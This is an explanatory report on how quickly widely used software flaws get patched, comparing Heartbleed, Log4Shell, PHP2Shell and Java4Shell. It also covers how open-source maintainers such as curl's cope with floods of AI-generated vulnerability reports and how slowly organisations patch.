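Those tools succeeded because they made similar corrections over and over. AI can repair many different kinds of mistake, at best as accurately as an expert. If such systems become cheap and widely available, the cost of repairing a flaw could fall much as it did in the late 1990s. But a security fix, unlike a date correction, has to withstand people who are looking for a way around it.

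## What happened when one widely used component had to be fixed everywhere?

The people who fixed the year 2000 bug knew their deadline and faced no attackers. A closer precedent for a hurried repair is an emergency in which one component turns out to be dangerous across much of the internet. Four such emergencies between 2014 and 2026 show roughly how quickly operators can fix a single component and how much they leave unfixed.

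### Heartbleed, April 2014

Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords, customers' data or the site's private key, the secret that proves the site is genuine. Such attacks left no trace in ordinary logs, so most operators could not tell whether anyone had stolen data.

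In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that the flaw had exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites. The range is wide because they began scanning two days after the announcement, when many sites had already patched, and had to estimate how many were vulnerable at first.

Nobody had organised a large-scale repair in advance. A Google engineer found the flaw in March 2014, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently soon afterwards. OpenSSL's maintainers released the fix on 7 April, after learning that day of the second discovery. A few companies, such as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a private warning, but most operators heard about the flaw and the fix at the same time.

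Two days after the announcement, the 100 most popular sites had all patched, but 11% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Patching had almost stopped after about two weeks, and nearly two months after the announcement, 3% of those encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

The update prevented further theft, but attackers might already have copied a site's keys. To be safe, a site also had to create a new key and obtain a new certificate, the digital document that ties a key to the site's name. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificate within the following month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen. Fewer than 9% of the sites still vulnerable after two days therefore completed the repair, although far more had installed the patch.

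Durumeric and colleagues also emailed the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. Those who received the email patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than a group that had not yet received one, so some of the delay came from operators not knowing their servers were vulnerable. Other systems stayed vulnerable for years. In January 2017, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices.

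### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that Java programs use to record what they do. It let a stranger run commands on the machine, and it was easy to exploit.

Operators could find most Heartbleed-affected websites by scanning them from outside. Log4j was much harder to find because it was usually inside other software. Google engineers who examined the main public collection of Java components in December 2021 found that more than 80% of the affected components included Log4j only indirectly, often through a chain five components long.

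An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November. Details leaked on 9 December, before most users had a fix, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j rushed out a release. The fix was incomplete, so they issued further updates during the month, and operators who had patched promptly had to patch again. CISA ordered federal agencies to act by 23 December and kept a public list of affected products, with contributions from companies and researchers.

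The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the response in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*. One federal department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, roughly 18 years of full-time work for one person. Much of the work in such cases is finding the component rather than replacing it. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it noted that nobody had complete records of attacks.

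Some machines became vulnerable again after repair. The security company Tenable reported in late 2022 that the share of machines with the flaw had fallen from 10% to 2.5%. But 29% of vulnerable machines had the flaw again after a complete repair, for example because somebody installed another product containing an old copy of the component. In the same data, 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine.

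The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", and so far that looks realistic. The software company Sonatype counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, and about 40 million of them (13%) were vulnerable versions. People were still building software with the flaw four years after a free fix came out. The number of exposed machines can't be read from the download count, because automatic systems make many of the downloads, often repeatedly.

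### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is the popular name for two memory-safety flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites. Each could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in, and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. They are in the code that manages memory and handles errors, which PHP uses for nearly every request.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which disclosed an end-of-life version. The scan measured how widely PHP is used, not how many systems an attacker could break into, and it left out machines that outsiders can't see. Sanabria, a security practitioner, pointed out that PHP also runs the control pages of old home routers, storage devices and corporate network equipment.

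#### Two years from suspicion to repair

PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when a developer noticed signs of one of the two flaws while fixing something found in a security audit. The security company Quarkslab had spent two months on the audit, PHP's first external one in years. The budget limited the audit's scope, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

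The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why no fix followed. The security team drafted several, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing many outside developers to make changes. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on which risk to take. Nobody had yet found a practical attack, and the few people who understood the code had other work. Greig writes that officials took no action, but the PHP Foundation describes work that stopped and restarted for months and calls the delay a "structural failure".

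AI raised the priority of fixing the flaw. Calif, a security firm working in an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, began auditing PHP with an OpenAI model on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later it reported that a stranger could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. PHP's developers had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but the PHP Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how serious the problem was.

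From 11 August, the repair was the Foundation's top security priority, and several people worked on it full time, eventually through nights and weekends. OpenAI says it led the wider coalition, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Companies that distribute PHP received the patch early so they could have updates ready. Cloudflare and others prepared filters to block attacks before they reached a vulnerable server.

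#### The leak

The plan was to publish everything on 22 October, but the two CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack and deleted it, but copies spread and helped people trying to build an exploit.

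Early on 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard released products containing the fix before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while other users were still waiting. Greig received no reply from Chainguard about this. PHP's developers released the fix at 14:00 UTC, a day ahead of schedule. They could not release it as soon as the news leaked because they were still packaging it.

So for most of a day, operators knew a flaw existed but had no patch to install. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that the official advice was to take websites offline until the patch arrived. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of sites. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to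 their services.

Attackers may have known about the flaw even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak. Either someone had already passed the information on or an attacker had found the flaw independently.

#### How fast operators patched

No scans like those for Heartbleed show what share of servers operators patched each day, but individual accounts show what took time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked. They also had to restart their servers after installing the update, because a server keeps running the old code until it is restarted.

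Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours because they already had a list of which PHP version each server ran and had automated the upgrade. Companies without such a list had to make one during the emergency.

Filters protected some servers before they were patched. CrowdSec, which sells a filter, had a rule working 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. But Deniz notes that when Cloudflare invited the public to use the PHP flaws to get past its own filter, somebody succeeded. A filter can therefore give operators more time to patch, but they still need to patch.

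#### What remained

The regular fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, the developers published minimal source code corrections, which someone still had to build into a working update. Older versions received no fix. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, according to Greig.

Outdated software was common before the emergency, both in PHP and in other products. In *The Last of the Apaches*, Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026) studied six widely used products on 44.3 million internet-facing servers. At least six million of the servers, or about 14%, ran an end-of-life version of one or more of these products. The owner of an appliance that contains PHP also has to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix, if it still supports the appliance.

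### Attempts, decoys and break-ins

News reports in the week after the release seemed to disagree about whether attackers were succeeding because many of them were describing different things.

Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted by Constantin, said its network had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Most failed. CrowdSec found that half of the addresses attacking its customers sent only one request in five days, while known methods needed several requests to the same server. Only 24 addresses ever sent ten or more requests to a single CrowdSec sensor. VulnCheck found hundreds of supposed exploits online, but very few were genuine.

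Some attackers succeeded against decoys, which are servers that researchers leave vulnerable to observe attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successes recorded by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had set up the decoys to make the attack easier, so the successes prove that exploitation was possible but not that it would work reliably on ordinary websites.

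Evidence of real victims came later and is thinner. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported a claim by the security company Dream that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers allegedly used PHP2Shell to get into a firewall, then a separate Linux flaw to gain full control.

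*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 25 servers in apparently the same campaign. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. If Dream is right, the damage to those victims was serious, but this was a targeted operation using a tool built for one make of firewall.

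| What people counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts across Cloudflare's network | Millions | To 22 October |
| Requests to decoys and monitors run by a laboratory in Delft | More than 50,000, from over 600 addresses | To 26 October |
| Attempts blocked by CrowdSec's sensors | 10,073, from 1,187 addresses | 21 to 25 October |
| Successes on Karimi's decoys | 35 | To 26 October |
| Successful exploitations seen by GreyNoise | At least 6 | To 29 October |
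| Systems in the campaign alleged by Dream | 24 or 25 | Reported in late October |
| Mass compromises | None known | To 26 October |

The numbers of attempts differ so much mainly because Cloudflare handles far more traffic than the others. None of these counts can be used to estimate the number of victims.

### Did people overreact?

On 3 December, Irei was still asking whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction by the security industry. Little happened, as with the year 2000 bug, and the people who raised the alarm can say their warnings were the reason.

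This time there is some evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If patching had been the main reason for the calm, attackers should have broken into large numbers of unpatched servers, including hundreds of thousands on end-of-life versions. By 26 October they had not, so the better explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, told Politico that officials had expected attackers to move much faster, as Constantin reports. Sanabria thought defenders had "lucked out", at least so far.

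But on 21 October, nobody could rely on that luck. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. A researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as a prize. The security company Trail of Bits later said it had an attack that worked on ordinary configurations, and kept it private. CrowdSec warned that a reliable public exploit could change the situation within days. It cited React2Shell, an earlier flaw in a popular web framework, where the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

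Rapid patching was therefore a sensible response to what people knew, and the publicity probably helped some security teams get the time and staff for it. Filtering or closing a site for a few hours was also a reasonable precaution where it caused little disruption. Shutting down a bank's or an airline's services is harder to justify, because it was certain to disrupt people who depended on them, while an attack might not have happened.

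### Java4Shell, November 2026

A month later, Calif found a flaw in Java in about an hour, for less than $200. Its name, Java4Shell, recalls Log4Shell, but the flaw was in Java itself, not in a component that programmers add to it. That made the exposure enormous in theory, because most large companies use Java.

Shubham Shah pointed out that the flaw was awkward to exploit and affected only certain chips. A company therefore had to know which chips its Java programs ran on to tell whether it was at risk.

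Oracle, which leads Java's development, issued a fix the same day. PHP's release came ten weeks after Calif's first PHP report, but PHP's developers had to change code that many outside programs relied on. A quick fix leaves little time for the private preparation that preceded the PHP release.

It is harder to know how many operators have installed the fix. Outsiders can often see which version of PHP a web server runs, but they usually can't see Java, and many products contain their own copy. Oracle's customers can update the copy they installed themselves, but they generally have to wait for suppliers to update the copies inside other products. If Java4Shell follows the pattern of Log4Shell, those bundled copies will stay unpatched longest.

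### The four emergencies compared

| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | PHP2Shell | Java4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could gain | Passwords, data and private keys | Control of the machine | Control of the web server | Serious on some chips, awkward to exploit |
| Possible exposure | 24% to 55% of popular encrypted sites | Products throughout the Java world, often through hidden components | PHP runs about 70% of websites | About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, but only some chips are affected |
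| Preparation | A few private warnings | About two weeks, cut short by a leak | Ten weeks, cut short by a leak | Very little, with a same-day fix |
| Fastest response | Top 100 sites within two days | Federal deadline two weeks after the leak | One team updated over 300 sites in 24 hours | Uptake unclear |
| What remained | 3% of leading encrypted sites after two months, and many old keys | 13% of downloads still vulnerable in 2025 | Perhaps half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch | Probably copies inside other products |

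Operators moved fastest where they knew they were running the component and could update it centrally. A large website's staff know what it runs and can change thousands of servers with one command. A hosting company can do the same for customers who don't know what PHP is. Since a few such organisations serve a large share of internet users, much of the public can become safer within days even when most affected machines are still unpatched.

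The rest takes years because some owners don't know they have the component, some are waiting for a supplier, and others have software so old that no supplier will help. More advance preparation doesn't solve these problems. PHP2Shell had the longest and best-organised preparation of the four, yet it may leave very many systems without a fix.

The speed of patching in the first few days is also a poor measure of a repair. Heartbleed sites that kept their old keys would have counted as patched, as would machines where Log4Shell was later reintroduced.

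### One component at a time, or hundreds at once?

In all four emergencies, defenders could give most of their attention to one problem. That would be impossible if hundreds of components needed urgent fixes in the same month.

PHP and Java have different developers, so some of the work could happen in parallel. But many of the same companies would be needed for each emergency. Calif found both of the 2026 flaws, and OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare all spent time preparing for the PHP release. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan based on that experience, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). People would not have to invent the procedure again, but following it would still take time.

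Operators can do the least work in parallel, because they have to apply every fix. If a hospital has five system administrators and an emergency like PHP2Shell takes each of them three days, one emergency uses 15 of the roughly 100 working days they have between them each month. They could handle six emergencies a month if they did nothing else, and 200 would take them two and a half years.

That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Much of the effort goes into finding affected systems, testing them and restarting them, and an organisation needn't repeat all of it for every flaw. Deniz's list of servers would be just as useful for the next PHP emergency. If suppliers released 50 fixes together, the hospital could test and restart its systems once instead of 50 times. But the fixes that were ready first would have to wait for the last, and attackers might find those flaws in the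 meantime. Combining fixes therefore makes sense for the many flaws that are hard to exploit, but not for flaws like Log4Shell.

Repairs would also be harder to keep secret. News of both Log4Shell and PHP2Shell leaked before the planned release, even though each involved a single project. If only one in ten of 200 private repairs leaked, the public would learn of about 20 flaws before operators had a fix, and operators could hardly take their sites offline each time.

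Attackers also have limited capacity. CrowdSec watched a group of about 400 addresses, most of which had earlier targeted React2Shell, switch to PHP2Shell in one morning and then disappear from its records of the attack. A group like that can't pursue 200 flaws with equal effort and would probably choose the easiest. Defenders could then concentrate on the same few, if they can tell in time which ones those are. That can be hard to judge, as experienced officials expected PHP2Shell to be much easier to exploit than it was.

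The number of machines left unpatched would be the hardest part to extrapolate from one emergency to many. A server running an abandoned version of PHP probably runs other abandoned software too, so many of the same machines would stay unpatched through each of 200 emergencies. The number of unsafe machines might grow slowly, but each would have more and more known flaws, and any one that worked would be enough for an attacker.

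## Can the people who maintain software write fixes fast enough?

Large companies that search their own code have so far kept up with the flaws they disclose. Open-source maintainers who receive bulk reports from outsiders have fixed a much smaller share of the flaws reported to them, and they spend much of their time deciding which reports matter.

### What a maintainer does with one report

In September 2025 the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, received three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that somebody on the seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. The team then decided whether the report described a security problem, which took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. They ran the reporter's test code, asked questions and dismissed most reports. If a flaw was genuine,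 they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem.

Deciding what counts as a flaw takes knowledge of how people use the software. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, gives the example of a program that only administrators can run. Somebody may report as a vulnerability that the program lets its users do things reserved for administrators, but nothing is wrong, because those users are already administrators.

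Maintainers often have to backport a fix, which means adapting it to older versions that people still use. In the weekly email *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, Daniel Stenberg reports that curl's latest release fixed 24 vulnerabilities and that backporting the fixes to three older versions took another 55 patches.

AI can now help with most of this work, but people still make the important decisions:

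| Step | What AI can do | What still waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the problem | Send a working demonstration with the report | Checking that it could happen in real use |
| Judge it | Suggest a severity, often too high | Deciding what the software is meant to protect against |
| Find the cause and write a fix | Write many fixes unaided | Choosing between the risks of different fixes |
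| Test the fix | Run tests and review the change | Deciding whether the cause has gone |
| Adapt it to older versions | Adapt an existing fix | Approving each patch |
| Publish it | Draft the security notice | Checking the notice and agreeing on a date |

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that Anthropic's vulnerability reports, including ones no person had checked, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Choosing a fix can take much longer, as it did for PHP's developers before PHP2Shell.

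The number of reports has also grown. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg describes a stretch of days when curl received about ten new reports a day. If each report takes two hours to assess, the 2025 rate would require about seven hours of work a week. Ten a day would require 140 hours a week, or three and a half full-time jobs, not including the time needed to write fixes.

### Companies that fix their own code

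The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its cases and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixes. The increase could be an early sign of trouble or just chance. These medians exclude flaws that vendors never fixed.

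Google's Chrome browser team has become slightly faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. The median time to fix them was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues also found three vendors that released many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI.

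If Mythos Preview had overwhelmed the companies in Project Glasswing, they should have become slower at fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. Mosk found no slowdown relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, did not have the model for their security teams, but they still passed on fixes for flaws in these companies' software as quickly as before, typically within a day.

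However, these results cover only flaws that companies have fixed and disclosed. The Glasswing partners found at least 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk estimated fewer than 3,000 extra disclosures in half a year. Mosk therefore thinks the companies may lack the capacity to fix the flaws they have not yet disclosed. If so, they are keeping up less well than the public record suggests.

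The old pace may also become too slow. In the months before Glasswing began, vendors fixed 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports about the partners' products within 90 days, and 35% of those about other companies' products. Under Project Zero's future 30-day limit, most flaws like these would become public before a fix existed. But vendors given 120 days may take most of that time even when they could work faster. Chrome's figures for AI-found flaws suggest that a well-staffed team can often fix them within 30 days.

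### Maintainers who receive reports from outside

Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports from different programmes led to a fix. They call reports curated when the finder selects and checks them before sending, and bulk when the finder sends large numbers to outside maintainers.

| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
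| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, another AI system | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated tests of the Linux kernel, 2019 to 2023 | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
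| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed nearly all of Big Sleep's reports but only about a quarter of those from syzbot, which predates AI models of this kind, so the use of AI does not by itself explain the low shares. Checking reports before sending them may help, but the programmes also differ in the software they cover and the severity of what they find. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures count fixes made within 90 days, while the others count fixes made by a certain date, which left maintainers little time to act on some recent reports.

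Results from a smaller programme suggest that the number of reports per project doesn't fully explain how few get fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an AI-assisted search by the author's own organisation that reported 120 findings to 15 projects, or eight each. Somebody checked every finding first, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each, and maintainers have fixed 12%. The smaller programme's figures are self-reported, and it may have chosen more responsive projects. Even a project that can handle eight reports from one sender may struggle if ten senders each report eight.

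### The dispute over Anthropic's record

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck called Anthropic's results "a staggering failure" because only 217 of its models' 37,966 findings had the status "fixed". Other figures on the same website look much less bad (Anthropic, 2026).

The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, some of which had not been reviewed. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629. Anthropic had therefore not reported nearly 33,000 candidates to maintainers, so the lack of fixes for those is not evidence that maintainers are slow.

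The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Many entries show little beyond a date and a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. Cornelißen points out that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported the dispute (Poireault, 2026).

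The same gap undermines Garrity's claim that only 15 more flaws were fixed between early September and early November. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period.

The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on what it is a share of:

| Fixed | Out of | Share | What the second number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% | Everything the models suspected, including what nobody has checked or reported |
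| 629 | 5,087 | 12% | All reports sent to maintainers |
| 464 | 1,871 | 25% | Reports that a security firm had reviewed |
| 165 | 3,216 | 5% | Reports sent directly, without that review |

The last two rows come from Lbath and colleagues and add up to the dashboard's 629 of 5,087. Anthropic splits the 5,087 into 1,862 reviewed reports and 3,225 direct reports, placing nine reports in a different group than Lbath and colleagues do.

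The fairest overall figure for judging maintainers is 12%, which is still low, partly because many of the reports are recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in early September, so more than half of the 5,087 had probably been with maintainers for about two months or less.

The trend since spring is more worrying. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first published totals, 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, on 22 May. Since then, Anthropic has sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers have fixed about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. If half of those need no fix, they would need almost two years.

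### Duplicates, harmless bugs and inflated ratings

Anthropic can't check its own findings fast enough. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck, and according to the dashboard, some confirmed flaws are still unreported because there is no capacity to report them. Of the findings whose details Anthropic had published by September, maintainers had fixed 18 before Anthropic told them.

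Anthropic's answer is OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October that sends findings straight to projects that ask for them. Penetration testers, who test systems by trying to break into them, checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. The reports carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later confirms them through its normal process. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws, so it offers little to those furthest behind.

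When reports go out unchecked, maintainers have to find the duplicates themselves. By 8 October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything, according to Poireault. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting some reports it had withdrawn and many that duplicated its other findings. The ledger's "duplicate" label applies only when two of Anthropic's own findings match. The sudden rise in duplicates is therefore weak evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws, although Garrity took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

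Severity ratings can mislead too. Among findings that both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who started with the findings Claude rated high or critical would be starting with nearly all of them. The real gap may be wider, because maintainers usually rate a finding when they publish a security notice, and they don't publish notices for reports they have dismissed.

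curl's experience shows why a high accuracy rate doesn't mean little work. In 2025, only about 5% of its security reports described real vulnerabilities. The quality of reports has since improved a great deal, but maintainers still have to sort them. After Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl, Stenberg joined OSS Scanner and received 45 findings at once. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg counted five of them as confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs.

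That is compatible with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are valid, because the figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, with priority for the most serious. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that a project may never fix because they fall outside what it tries to protect against. Most of curl's 45 reports described a real fault in the code but not a way to attack anyone.

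### How curl is coping

In October 2026, curl's maintainers decided to handle most security reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change part of a "survival strategy" and describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, which hosts curl's code. Only high-severity and critical flaws stay private, and more than 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity.

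Each report gets a public label while the maintainers assess it. They then mark it as an ordinary bug or as a vulnerability with a severity rating, and anyone can dispute the decision (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Outsiders can also help write the security notice and work out which versions contain the flaw.

Attackers can read public reports before a fix exists. That risk seems reasonable for flaws that are hard to exploit or do little damage, especially since other people with similar AI tools may find them anyway. Linux maintainers go further and ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. But if someone publicly reports a flaw as minor and it turns out to be serious, the maintainers can't make it secret again.

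Handling reports publicly has not stopped them from arriving in large numbers. In *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, Stenberg reported another 25 findings from OSS Scanner, all of low severity. The maintainers postponed them until after that week's release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce and 43 patches to adapt for older versions. Postponing them was sensible, but it means that curl, one of the best-organised projects, now has a backlog even in deciding which findings are flaws.

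### Can AI write the fixes too?

AI already writes fixes that maintainers accept. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Projects that support several old versions also need backports, which are fixes adapted to those versions. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted every backport submitted from PortGPT, an AI agent. Cheap models may soon be good enough for much of this work. In one test on real, published vulnerabilities, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for two of OpenAI's models.

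Results from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme suggest that a flaw is much more likely to get fixed if the report includes a patch. Security firms such as Calif use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects for flaws and report what they find, sometimes with a patch. Maintainers have accepted 69% of the programme's patches but fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. If each accepted patch fixed one flaw, the 506 fixes mean that the firms submitted at most about 730 patches, so roughly two thirds of the 2,118 reports had no patch. Other factors may partly explain the gap, since some of those reports may be too recent to have been fixed and the firms may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws.

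A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. It may block the reported attack without fixing the underlying flaw, or it may break something that no test covers. On one benchmark, a model working without other tools introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing old ones. A second AI can check the fixes, but it also makes mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time. If the human readings were all correct, the AI misjudged 15 fixes in every 100.

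AI-written fixes don't have to be perfect to be useful, since people's fixes fail too. Systems that test each fix thoroughly before anyone sees it, such as OpenAI's Defense Factory, get the best results, but most volunteer projects don't have access to one.

AI has brought curl more help, but also more code to review. Stenberg expects code from more contributors in 2026 than in any previous year, many of them first-timers whom AI has given the confidence to take part. In October, though, some were sending long AI-generated explanations of changes they didn't seem to understand. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes. The maintainers use AI to help review code, but a person still approves every change, and Stenberg now spends more time on reviews.

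More patches therefore help only if there are enough experienced people to judge them, and some projects are losing those people. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a skilled new team will appear by then, and curl may drop support for the library that summer.

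## Why do systems stay unpatched, and how does this differ between industries?

A fix protects a machine only after its operator installs it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired just 26% of the flaws on their systems that were listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Operators have the most reason to fix these flaws, because attackers have already exploited them.

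### What the overall figures count

Verizon counted a flaw as fully repaired only if an organisation had fixed it on every machine where scanners found it, so the 26% is not the share of machines that were patched. If a company patched 999 of its 1,000 laptops, the flaw counted as partly repaired. Organisations had fixed another 58% of the flaws on only some machines and 16% on none. The count also includes old flaws that still turned up in scans, whatever year CISA listed them.

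The 43 days run from when a flaw is detected to when it is fixed on the last affected machine. This figure can include only completed repairs, so it leaves out most of the flaws behind the 26%. A typical flaw therefore stays open somewhere in a company for longer than 43 days.

Qualys, which supplied much of Verizon's data, also counts instances, where an instance is one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of nine days from detecting an instance to closing it. This is compatible with the 43-day figure because a company with 100 affected laptops might fix half of them by day 9 and the last one on day 43.

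| What the figure counts | When the clock starts | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed on every affected machine in an organisation | No clock | 26% |
| Time until a company fixes the last affected machine | Detection | Median 43 days |
| Time until one machine is fixed | Detection | Median 9 days |
| Instances still open after four weeks | CISA's listing | 35% |
| Instances that look likely to stay open | CISA's listing | 9%, or about 47 million |

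Verizon thinks organisations fell behind mainly because they had more to do. The typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The data included 527 million instances of them in 2025, up from 69 million in 2022, though some of that growth may come from more thorough scanning. Verizon says the number of organisations in the data hardly changed, but Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) attributes a similar rise in completed repairs partly to "broader organizational coverage".

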